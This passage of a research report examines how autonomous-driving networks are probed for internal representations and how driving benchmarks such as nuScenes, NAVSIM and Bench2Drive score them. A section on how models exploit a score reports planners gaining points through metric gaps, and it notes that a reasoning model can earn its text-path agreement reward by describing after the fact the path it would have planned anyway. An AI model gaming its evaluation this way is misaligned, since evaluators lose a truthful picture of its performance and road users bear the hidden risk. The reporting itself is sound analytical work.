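is positive for pedestrians facing the road and negative for the others. The g's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. If the sign of s is right for 95% of a new set of pedestrians, the network represents their direction in a form that its later layers could easily use. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more complex one might work out the answer for itself.

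*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used probes to test whether driving models anticipate the movements of other vehicles. It examined a model trained by behaviour cloning, another by reinforcement learning, and SMART, an existing model that forecasts the paths of many vehicles at once. All three learned from Waymo's public recordings of traffic. The models received a map and the positions of the other vehicles, so the study couldn't show whether a network learns to find vehicles in camera images.

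The probes predicted which of 64 squares in the area around the car another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They did better with the models' activations than with the raw input, which suggests that the models had learned something about how vehicles move. For the behaviour-cloning model, this advantage stopped growing at about 10,000 training scenes. It was largest for simple movements such as driving straight, and much smaller for turns. With more data, the model also got better at disregarding distant vehicles, but it still didn't clearly separate nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away.

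The results were worse just before simulated collisions. For the behaviour-cloning model, the signal for nearby vehicles became clearly concentrated around the car only in the final second. A car at 40 km/h travels 11 metres in that time and needs almost three seconds to stop with moderate braking. The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern, though it crashed too rarely to give much data.

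Jeon and colleagues also removed the other vehicles from the simulation. The models then left the road more often and made less progress, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. They may have been using the other vehicles as a shortcut for working out where the road went. The effect shrank with more training data.

To test whether the models used their predictions, the team changed the activations directly. A probe's weights for a square also give the direction in which the activations must move to represent "this vehicle will be in that square". The team could therefore alter the prediction for one vehicle by computing

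g′ = g + αw

where g is the list of activations for that vehicle, w is the list of weights for the chosen square (averaged over the different times ahead), and α sets the size of the change. The later layers then processed the altered activations, and a second probe decoded the car's own plan. In some cases the team made another vehicle appear to be heading into the car's path, and in others it corrected a mistaken prediction. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for behaviour cloning, 37 of 58 for reinforcement learning and 40 of 64 for SMART.

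This is good evidence that the predictions affect the plan, at least some of the time. However, Jeon and colleagues decoded the new plans with a probe and did not test them by letting the car drive. Only 34 of the 181 cases involved correcting a mistake, so the study is weaker evidence on whether better predictions would prevent crashes.

Other networks may carry earlier signs of danger. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) fitted a probe to each of the representations of road users, the car itself and the map in three end-to-end models, including UniAD. It combined the probes' scores into a single warning with an average weighted toward the highest scores, so that one dangerous vehicle can stand out among many harmless ones. The study reports that, on all three models, its warnings had the best lead time, after a penalty, of the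 methods compared. If a probe can detect danger before the car reacts, the network may contain useful information that its planner does not use.

### Finding features without labels

A probe can find only what a researcher has thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, small network that researchers use to look for meaningful quantities without labels. It is useful because an activation usually has several meanings. The same activation might rise for both red lights and left turns, because the driving network has more things to represent than it has activations.

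The autoencoder first converts the list of activations, x, into a longer list of *features*, z, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild x from those features by multiplying z by a table of learned numbers, D. In the standard version, training minimises

L = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how much information the features lose. The second is a sparsity penalty, which is the total activity of the features multiplied by λ. Suppose the autoencoder can describe a scene with three features, giving an error of 0.10 and a total activity of 2, or with twenty features, giving an error of 0.05 and a total activity of 6. If λ is 0.02, the losses are 0.14 and 0.17, so training favours the description with three features. Both driving studies below use a common alternative, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active features in each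 scene.

The autoencoder's features are unlabeled, so researchers guess what each one represents from the scenes in which it is most active, then test the guess.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, applied this method to a small planner they had built. It takes one front-camera image, the car's motion over the last four seconds and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It proposes 50 paths and chooses the one with the lowest predicted error. The team trained it on 250,000 samples from a Waymo dataset of challenging situations, without teaching it to label objects. But its vision component had already been trained on other images, so its visual features did not come from driving data alone.

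The features formed four groups, for left turns, right turns, fast straight driving and slow straight driving. The groups matched the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes, but the match is less impressive because the instruction was part of the input. When the team varied each input separately, the image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and combinations of the image with other inputs accounted for another 18.5%, so about a third of the variation depended on what the camera showed.

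The team then used *counterfactual image edits*, which change one thing in an image and leave every other input the same. Any change in the plan must come from the intended edit or from flaws that the editing software introduces. In one example, turning green lights red caused a large shift in a few features, and the planner switched from driving on to stopping. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path.

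The planner clearly reacts to traffic lights in some scenes, but it is harder to show which features are responsible. If the planner stops at a red light because a feature rises, then increasing that feature directly should cause more braking. Across edits that added red lights, stop signs or pedestrians, the direction of the effect matched this prediction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation was only 0.17, so a feature's response to an edit explained about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. Gagvani and colleagues tested the planner only against recordings, so they could not measure how the changes would affect a car in motion.

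### A car ahead that stands in for a red light

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, used sparse autoencoders to find a shortcut in another research model, GTRS. GTRS scores each possible path separately for progress, collisions, obeying traffic lights and other aspects of driving, so researchers can trace how a feature affects each score.

Several features responded to a car directly ahead. They affected the collision scores much more strongly for paths that would hit that car, as they should. But one of them also affected the traffic-light score. In the recordings, a car close ahead often coincides with a junction or a red light, so the model had learned to associate the two. The association is usually right, but it could mislead the model if the car ahead ran a red light.

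The researchers then switched off three features that seemed to harm the model's driving. The model's overall score on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, rose from 0.496 to 0.593. Scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road improved, but the score for progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The edit therefore made the driving more cautious, but this does not show that it corrected a misunderstanding.

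The autoencoder chosen for the study captured 99.5% of the variation in the model's activations, but inserting it lowered the driving score from 0.524 to about 0.497. The missing 0.5% evidently contained information that mattered for driving.

In a second model, iPad, removing the rear camera's images did not change the features at all. A car's list of sensors is therefore weak evidence of which ones its network uses. This is relevant to the dispute between Waymo and Tesla, because lidar and radar help only if the software has learned to rely on them in the right conditions.

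### Removing objects from the picture

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, used image edits to test a much larger model, Alpamayo 1, one of the NVIDIA models that write out reasons for their driving. A written reason may not match what determined the path, so they measured how the edits changed the path itself.

They took 210 front-camera images from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. Image-generation software removed one object at a time and filled the gap with plausible background, producing 3,062 edited images. Alpamayo generates several possible paths for each image, so the team averaged them and calculated how far the average path moved:

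AD = (1/T) Σ ‖p′ₜ − pₜ‖

Here pₜ is the car's planned position at step t with the original image, p′ₜ is its planned position with the edited image, and T is the number of steps. Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres on average, compared with 0.48 for a traffic light, 0.46 for a person and 0.35 for a car. Removing a red light had over three times the effect of removing a green one. These results are broadly sensible, although larger objects may also have more effect because removing them changes more of the image.

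Other results were strange. In one scene, a tennis racket affected the path more than any other object. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road mattered more than one stepping in front of the car. However, Alpamayo's paths are partly random, and only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank across runs with three different random seeds. Even among the three most influential objects in a scene, fewer than 40% stayed in the top three. The tennis racket's high rank may therefore be partly due to chance.

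Panda and colleagues also followed each change through the model's layers. In about 17% of cases, removing an object barely altered the summary that the language model passes to the part that generates paths, but the accuracy of the path still changed by more than the median amount. In another 17%, the summary changed by more than the median but the accuracy did not. If the two changes were unrelated, each group would contain about 25% of cases, so they were linked, but only loosely.

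The test conditions were also unusual, because the model received one still image with its other cameras blanked out. This makes it easier to isolate an object's effect, but without motion or a wider view, the model may rely on different cues than it would in a moving car.

### CW-Net, a planner that has to use named concepts

All these methods examine a network after training, so researchers must show separately that the network uses what they find. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that is built to use what researchers find in it. The team came from MIT and Motional, and *Nature* published the final version in 2026.

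The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) keeps most of an existing planner but replaces its final layer. A classifier converts the planner's internal summary of the scene into scores for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The new final layer uses only these scores to choose a path. Engineers train the system both to predict the concepts and to imitate the original planner's decisions. The training data contained 130 million labelled examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

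The team tested CW-Net in a Motional car on closed sites with a safety driver. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, writing for Motional, says that they also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas. He describes the planner as an earlier, experimental version with notable gaps, and says that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of leading algorithms in benchmark tests. The driver's expectations turned out to be wrong in three situations:

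- **A traffic cone.** The car repeatedly stopped near a cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the reason. When the researchers removed it, the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle there.
- **A cyclist.** The car stopped for a cyclist every time, so the driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. CW-Net indicated that it wasn't. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and that a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car.
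- **Parked cars.** The driver also had the wrong expectation of the car's behaviour near parked cars. In this test, a version of CW-Net ran alongside the planner and its concepts did not determine the decision, so they were weaker evidence of the reason for the car's behaviour.

The cyclist case shows why good driving is not enough to show that a car understands the road. From the driver's seat, a planner that recognised cyclists would have looked the same as one that ignored them and relied on the emergency brakes. After seeing the display, the driver was more careful around the cyclist. MIT News reports that in larger online studies, the explanations also helped non-specialists predict what a car would do.

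But the concept labels were often wrong. In the preprint, their average precision was 23%, so when CW-Net reported a concept, it was usually absent. Their average recall was 77%, so CW-Net detected about three-quarters of the cases in which a concept was present. Precision can be this low for a rare concept even when false alarms are infrequent. If a concept is present in 1% of moments and CW-Net detects it in 77% of those, false alarms in only 2.6% of the remaining moments would reduce precision to 23%.

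The label for bicycles performed worst, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.00, so it almost never identified a bicycle correctly. It would probably not have appeared near any cyclist, whether or not the original planner represented cyclists. The driver was right to be extra cautious, but only the later analysis showed why.

Motional and MIT call the explanations "causally faithful" because the scores determine the path. This is an advantage over explanations written after the decision, but it guarantees only that the car used a score, not that the score's label is accurate. The label "approaching stopped vehicle" was wrong about the road near the cone, but it still helped to explain why the car stopped there.

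### What this means for the four views

None of these studies examined a network that Tesla, Waymo or Wayve uses to carry passengers. Most of the models are small or built for research, and the largest, Alpamayo, was tested on single images. Jeon and colleagues used about 90,000 scenes of nine seconds each, or 225 hours of driving. By Elluswamy's estimate, Tesla's fleet can produce that much in under five seconds. A much larger network might learn better representations, or shortcuts that are harder to find.

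Gagvani and colleagues' planner responded to red lights and stop signs without object labels in its driving data, which is the most encouraging result for those who want cars to learn driving from data alone. Jeon and colleagues also found that more data made their models depend less on irrelevant vehicles. But the models still detected the most dangerous vehicles too late, and training them to imitate ordinary driving did little to correct this. Tesla and Wayve could reasonably reply that this is why they also train on simulated near misses.

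GTRS gives some support to the case for explicit structure, because its separate scores made the traffic-light shortcut easier to find. But the shortcut affected one of those scores, which shows that an output with a clear name can still be based on the wrong evidence. Engineers therefore need to test what causes an output as well as how often it is right. The cyclist case is stronger support for independent checks, because the emergency brakes worked when the planner did not.

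CW-Net and the risk probes could also help engineers plan for failures, by warning a driver or triggering a safe stop, but they would first have to be much more precise. At 23% precision, a system that called a remote assistant whenever it detected a concept would make more than three unnecessary calls for every useful one.

The shortcuts fit Cummings's complaint that learned systems detect patterns without a sense of cause. But the models that changed their plans when their predictions changed were doing more than matching whole scenes to actions. In Endsley's terms, these studies mostly tested perception and projection, and they provide little evidence about comprehension. A researcher could test comprehension more directly by editing a picture of a person with a hand on a stop sign, changing only whether the pole is loose or fixed to the ground. The test would be whether the car still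 plans to drive on after stopping.

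## What driving benchmarks measure

Researchers usually judge how well a network drives by comparing it with other models on a benchmark, a public set of driving scenes with a fixed scoring method. They rarely examine the network's internal workings. A high score is evidence of understanding only if a model that misunderstood the road would score badly, which is not the case on several well-known benchmarks.

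### Why perception scores are not enough

Many benchmarks score perception. A model's detection score rises when it finds more of the labelled objects in a set of recordings, locates them more accurately and reports fewer objects that aren't there. This is a good way to compare detectors, but it gives most objects equal weight, as does training a detector separately. On a street with 40 labelled objects, a detector that misses only the woman beside the van finds 97.5% of them, the same share as one that misses only a car parked across the street.

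A good detection score also doesn't show that the planner uses what the detector finds. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested this on VAD, a research model that detects objects, maps the road and plans a path. When they replaced all its camera images with blank ones, its detection score fell from 45.5 to zero, but the average error of its planned path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the images but halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres, so VAD was planning mainly from the car's own motion.

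### Displacement error on nuScenes

VAD's 0.37 metres is a displacement error, which was then the usual planning score on the nuScenes dataset. It is the average distance between the positions a model plans for the next three seconds and the positions the human driver reached. The test is open-loop because the model's plans don't affect the path of the recorded car.

The score counts any departure from the driver's path as error. If the driver in the street scene passed the van at a steady 40 km/h, a model that braked and waited for the woman would end up many metres behind the recorded car and score badly. One that kept the driver's speed but passed half a metre closer to her would have an error of only about half a metre.

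Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, showed that a small network could score well without camera or lidar data. The network took in only 21 numbers, which gave the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD.

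The network's collision rate was slightly higher than VAD's, at 0.19% against 0.14%, but that is a difference of two or three cases in 4,819. The collision check was also crude, because it divided the road into half-metre squares and counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions. Researchers derived the left, right or straight command from where the human went in the next three seconds, so the command also gave the network part of the answer.

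Li and colleagues got a similar error, 0.35 metres, without using the past positions. They found that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where carrying on as before is usually right. An average over such data can hide improvements. When they trained a simple camera-based planner to map the road as well as plan, its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, but its overall rate rose because there were so few turns.

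Zhai and colleagues called their network an impractical toy that could not drive a real car. These results are now dated, and researchers designed later benchmarks partly to avoid the same problems.

### A rule-based planner on nuPlan

In a closed-loop test, a model's actions change what it encounters next. nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving, runs both open-loop and closed-loop tests. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares learned planners with planners that follow hand-written rules in nuPlan.

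The simplest of the rule-based planners was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which is more than twenty years old. It follows the centre of the lane and sets the car's acceleration with the formula

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s\* the safety margin and a the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ controls how the car eases off as it nears its target speed. With a = 1 m/s², v₀ = 15 m/s, s\* = 15 metres and δ = 4, a car travelling at 10 m/s with a 30-metre gap accelerates at 0.55 m/s². If the gap shrinks to 7.5 metres, it brakes at 3.2 m/s².

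Dauner and colleagues extended this rule into a planner called PDM-Closed. It generates 15 possible paths from five target speeds and three positions in the lane, simulates each for four seconds, and follows the one that scores best on progress, comfort and obeying traffic rules. If even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner makes an emergency stop. The table compares its scores with those of other planners, on a scale from 0 to 100.

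| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, recorded traffic | Closed-loop score, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open, a model given only the centre line of its route and the car's own motion, matched human paths better than the more sophisticated models did, but it drove badly because its errors compounded. The recorded human path scored only 80 in traffic that reacted to the car, because a fixed path cannot adjust when other cars behave differently than they did in the recording.

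The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, had advantages that it would lack on a real road. The simulator gave every planner the exact position of each object and a perfect map. PDM-Closed chose its paths with a formula very similar to nuPlan's score. The reacting traffic followed IDM, as PDM-Closed did, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that this may favour planners that make the same assumptions. According to *Mosaic* (2026), the best open-source method on nuPlan is now a learned planner, FlowDrive, although PDM-Closed still does well.

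### NAVSIM

nuPlan's closed-loop test cannot evaluate models that drive from camera images, because it doesn't generate images of what the car would see after leaving the recorded path. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a compromise. Its designers began with 120 hours of nuPlan recordings and removed the easy scenes, those in which a car that held its speed and direction would score above 0.8. They also removed scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8, partly because many of these had faulty labels. This left about 103,000 samples for training and 12,000 for testing. The filtering cut the average score for holding speed and direction from 79% to 22%, while the human score rose from 91% to 95%.

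In each NAVSIM test, a model receives sensor data up to one moment and plans the next four seconds. Software then simulates the car following that plan while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. Because the model cannot revise its plan and other drivers cannot react to the car, the 2026 survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* classes NAVSIM as an open-loop test, even though it scores the outcome of a plan rather than its distance from the path the human driver took.

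The score for each scene is

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC (no collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. EP (ego progress) is the car's progress along the route as a share of the safe progress that PDM-Closed could make. TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car would soon hit another vehicle if it kept its speed and direction. C (comfort) depends on how smoothly the car drives.

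Suppose a car hits nothing, stays on the road, makes 80% of the possible progress, keeps a safe margin and drives smoothly. Its score is (5×0.8 + 5×1 + 2×1)/12 = 11/12, or 0.92. If the same plan took the car outside the drivable area, the score would be 0.

Models with no view of the road no longer score well. A network that received only the car's motion and a navigation command scored 65.6 out of 100, while several camera-based models scored about 84. One of those, TransFuser, trained on one processor for a day and matched PARA-Drive, which trained on 80 processors for three days. The recorded human drivers scored 94.8, and *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a model that scored 94.6.

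However, a planner can score close to human drivers and still cause more collisions. DriveSuprim, another leading planner, scores 93.5. It makes more progress than the human drivers did (91.3 against 87.5), which partly offsets the points it loses for collisions, which the human drivers never had. Its average NC score of 98.6 means it caused a collision in at least 1.4% of scenes, or about 170 of the 12,000. Some of these collisions might not happen on a real road, where the other driver could brake.

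The original NAVSIM score also leaves out stop signs and traffic lights. A car that drove straight past the road worker's stop sign would lose no points unless it hit or nearly hit something, or left the road. Four seconds is too short to test whether a car waits for the worker to turn the sign.

NAVSIM v2 also scores how well a model obeys traffic lights, drives in the right direction and keeps to its lane, but it still doesn't cover stop signs. It also tests whether a model can recover from its own errors, using a method described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Software generates images from positions that the car might have reached after its first four seconds, and the model plans again from each one. The positions closest to where the first plan ended count most towards a second score. The benchmark multiplies this by the first plan's score, so a model that gets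 0.9 and then 0.7 ends up with 0.63.

NAVSIM v2 doesn't penalise a model for a fault that the human driver also committed, as *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains. This means a model can cross a line to get round an obstacle, as the driver did, without losing points, but it can also copy the driver's bad habits without losing points. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) has one of the best NAVSIM v2 scores, at 90.1.

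### CARLA and Bench2Drive

CARLA is an open-source simulator that renders streets with computer graphics, so a model can drive through them and get new camera images at every step. Its standard test used routes of 7 to 10 km, which were hard to finish without an error. Bench2Drive, now the most common closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end models, replaced them with 220 routes of about 150 metres. According to *iPad* (2025), each route contains one safety-critical event, and the routes test five skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs.

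The main result is the driving score. For each route, the software multiplies the percentage completed by a penalty factor for every infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. It then averages the route scores. A car that finishes after hitting a vehicle and running a red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. One that finishes after hitting a pedestrian scores 50, the same as one that stops safely halfway. The success rate, the share of routes a car completes without any infraction, is therefore a better guide to safety.

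Scores have risen quickly. UniAD has a driving score of 45.8 and a success rate of 16%. SparseDriveV2 reaches 89.2 and 70%, and BevAD reaches 88.1 and 73%, but both still fail on more than a quarter of the routes.

Bench2Drive is weaker evidence of how a system handles unfamiliar situations than its difficult scenarios suggest. Its test routes cover the same 44 types of event as its training set, which has 2 million images from 10,000 short clips according to *AdaWM* (2025). In *SteerVLA*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) picked out 11 "long-tail" scenarios and report that their system beat the best earlier methods by 8.0 points on these and by 4.8 overall. But they trained it on a dataset whose creators had deliberately included extra examples of rare events, so scenarios that may be rare on real roads were not rare in the system's training.

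### Rare scenes with human ratings

Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) contains 4,021 recorded segments of real driving, about 12 hours by Waymo's count, that show unusual events with a frequency below 0.03% in everyday driving. Waymo argues that existing benchmarks contain mostly ordinary scenes and that displacement error cannot properly score situations with several good responses.

The Rater Feedback Score replaces displacement error. People rate several possible paths for each scene, and a model scores well if its plan is close to one they rated highly. If raters liked both stopping behind a fallen tree and edging around it, a model could score well with either. Displacement error could heavily penalize stopping if the recorded driver had gone around the tree.

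Of these benchmarks, this one tests rare situations most directly, but it is still open-loop. A model that plans a sensible first few seconds around the tree gets full credit, whether or not it could handle the oncoming car that appears next. Scenes can also look unusual without being hard to drive through. For nuReasoning, a dataset with written explanations, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept only scenes in which the unusual element changed how the car drove.

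### How models exploit a score

A model can score higher without driving better if the score leaves something out. UniAD originally adjusted its planned paths to avoid other road users. Li and colleagues found that the adjustment cut its collision rate on nuScenes from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate at which its paths crossed the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%. The adjustment looked like an improvement because the usual scores counted collisions with road users but not with kerbs.

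NAVSIM has a similar gap in how it scores events behind the car. It doesn't penalize a model when another vehicle hits the car from behind, so learning what is happening there does little to improve the model's score. That could help explain why Motzkus and Bernhard found that removing the rear camera's images made no difference to the features in iPad.

Some teams train their models on the same formula used to evaluate them. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the NAVSIM score both to build its training reward and to evaluate the result. This is legitimate, and it works well where the formula rewards something we want. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a training objective for traffic lights and stop signs, among other things, to UniAD, whose success rate on Bench2Drive's traffic-sign routes rose from 14% to 55%. But training on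 the formula would also teach a model to ignore whatever the formula omits. NAVSIM also has no standard validation set, as *S2Planner* (2026) points out. A team that trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score is partly selecting for luck.

Faults in a benchmark's software can also inflate scores. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found two serious faults in Bench2Drive. One affects its comfort score, which is the share of one-second pieces of a drive that are smooth. Pieces in which the car is stationary count as smooth, so a model that gets stuck keeps gaining comfort points. Across eight models, the correlation between comfort and time spent standing still was 0.97, but it fell to 0.06 when the researchers measured comfort per metre driven.

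The other fault affects the driving score itself. Bench2Drive's default controller turns a model's planned path into steering, but it often discards the plan and steers towards the next point on the route, in some scenarios in more than half of all frames. When the researchers disabled this behaviour on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's barely changed. A program that used no sensor data and followed the route at 5 metres per second scored 48.6 with the default controller. Ten routes are too few for precise comparisons, but much of UniAD's score clearly came from the benchmark's software. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also noticed that UniAD handled perception and prediction well but that its planner made little use of either.

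### Do offline scores predict how a model drives?

Open-loop tests are fast and repeatable, while a closed-loop test can take hours per model, so open-loop scores would be very useful if they predicted closed-loop results. *NAVSIM* compared 151 planners in the nuPlan simulator and found that its score correlated with closed-loop driving better than displacement-based scores did for every type of planner tested.

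In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for models tested on both real recordings and Bench2Drive. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. The correlation between displacement error and driving score was −0.36 across seven models. Lower error is better, so a perfect predictor would have given −1, and with so few models −0.36 could easily be chance. The correlation between NAVSIM score and driving score was 0.90 across the eight models below.

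| Model | NAVSIM score | No collision | Progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

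Progress alone predicted the driving score better (0.83) than avoiding collisions did (0.45). SafeDrive had the best collision score but came only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, because Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving, but their own data don't support this well. The driving score used in this comparison leaves out the penalty for slowness, and SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both beat it in closed loop. A more likely reason may be that each design was trained separately for the two benchmarks, on real images for one and computer graphics for the other. The correlation therefore shows that good designs tend to do well on both benchmarks, but not that one trained model's offline score predicts how it will drive.

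Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues ran a more controlled test while developing BevAD, which, like many planners, represents the scene as a grid viewed from above (*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, 2026). They kept the training data the same and varied how much detail from the grid reached the planner. With all 10,000 cells, it succeeded on 36% of Bench2Drive routes. When they removed the outer edges and merged the remaining cells into 375 larger ones, it succeeded on 57%. The open-loop error hardly changed, going from 1.45 to 1.43 metres.

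The researchers suspect that the detailed grid encouraged the planner to memorise landmarks, a form of shortcut learning. Its attention, which measures how much it drew on each cell, was often on distant, hidden or irrelevant places. In one case it attended strongly to a red light but drove through it anyway. Such failures are so rare that they barely affect an average. Earlier work had found that finer grids improve object detection, so a change that raises a perception score can make driving worse.

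Open-loop error did detect a planner that had lost too much information, though it missed one that had learned the wrong things from the information it had. When Holtz and colleagues merged the cells further, into 240, the success rate fell to 41% and the error rose to 1.73 metres. NAVSIM did somewhat better. In a version of BevAD trained on real recordings, leaving the cells unmerged lowered the NAVSIM score from 86.6 to 85.6. The score moved in the right direction, but few researchers would guess from a one-point drop that the same choice could lower the closed-loop success rate by 15 percentage points.

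Open-loop scores may be more reliable when a team compares versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures both fell in a regular pattern as models in a single family grew larger, though the pattern did not hold across different designs. A company could therefore reasonably use open-loop tests to track its own progress, but not to claim that its design is better than a competitor's.

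All of these studies judge driving in a simulator, and none compares scores with interventions or crashes on real roads. The closed-loop tests are also far too small to estimate how often a car would crash. Bench2Drive's 220 routes total about 33 km, and a model that passed all of them could still fail about one in 73 similar encounters, at the usual 95% confidence limit.

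## Whether written reasoning improves driving in rare situations

Most benchmarks score the path a model plans but not its reasons. Some researchers and companies want a driving model to write its reasons before it plans. For example, the model might write that the car should stop and wait because a road worker is holding a stop sign. Supporters expect the text to improve driving in unfamiliar scenes, because writing it makes the model pick out what matters and use its language component's general knowledge. They also expect the text to show people why the car acted as it did. A model could provide either benefit without the other. For instance, training on written reasons might improve its driving even if the reasons it writes have little influence on its path.

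### How Alpamayo-R1 produces a reason and a path

A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model that engineers have also trained to output a driving path. NVIDIA describes one in detail in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025).

The model receives two seconds of video from two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, along with the car's recent motion. An *image encoder* cuts each picture into small patches and converts them into tokens, 160 per picture in NVIDIA's example. The tokens go to the *language backbone*, Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had already trained on 3.7 million visual questions and answers to give it some physical common sense. The backbone writes a short *chain of causation*, which states a driving decision and its causes, such as moving right within the lane because construction barriers block the left side.

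A smaller network, the *path decoder*, then plans about six seconds of driving. It receives the backbone's internal representation of the images, motion and text, and produces an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the car turns) for each tenth of a second. It starts from random values and improves them in a few steps:

a′ = a + δ·v(a, o, r)

Here a is the current list of values, o is what the car has observed, r is the written reason, δ is the step size and v is the decoder's estimate of the change needed. Suppose the first acceleration starts at 1 m/s² and the right value is −4 m/s². If the decoder correctly estimates a change of −5, each step with δ = 0.2 lowers the value by 1, so five steps bring it to −4. The written reason is an input to this calculation, so it can affect the path, but the decoder may learn to give it little weight.

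NVIDIA trained the model on 700,000 labelled video segments. Its researchers had found that the reasons in earlier datasets were often vague, such as a need for caution, or referred to events that happened after the driver's decision. Annotators of the new data had to pick a decision from a fixed list and explain it using only the two seconds of video before a chosen moment, which was usually half a second before the driver reacted. Language models such as GPT-5 produced most of the labels under similar rules.

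NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning with three rewards. For the first, another AI model graded each explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference. The second favoured smooth paths that stayed close to the human driver's and avoided collisions. For the third, software converted the path into simple actions, such as slowing or steering left, and gave a reward of 1 if the text matched those actions in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. This discourages a model from writing "stop" and driving on, but a model can also earn the reward by learning to describe the path it would have planned anyway.

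### NVIDIA's comparison with and without reasons

NVIDIA compared the model with a version trained on the same driving data to output only a path. In an open-loop test on difficult scenes, writing reasons reduced the average error over six seconds by about 13%, from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. (Each figure counts only the best of six proposed paths.) On more ordinary scenes the error fell by only 5%, from 0.834 to 0.794 metres. Supporters of reasoning would predict a larger gain in difficult scenes. However, a third version, which listed manoeuvres such as gentle braking without giving causes, had an error of 0.928 metres on the difficult scenes, so about half of the gain there came from naming the action rather than explaining it.

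The closed-loop evidence is more limited. NVIDIA ran 75 difficult simulated scenarios in which other road users repeated their recorded movements. The share of scenarios in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, with margins of error of 3 and 2 points. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scenario. When NVIDIA counted only close encounters that were the car's fault, the distance driven per event barely changed, at 0.86 and 0.87 km. The company also reports that a test car drove through city traffic without human intervention, but does not say how far it drove.

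NVIDIA's reinforcement-learning results show that explanations can improve while driving gets worse. The company trained a small version of the model with different combinations of rewards:

| Training | Path error | Explanation score (0–5) | Agreement of text and path (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for explanations | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
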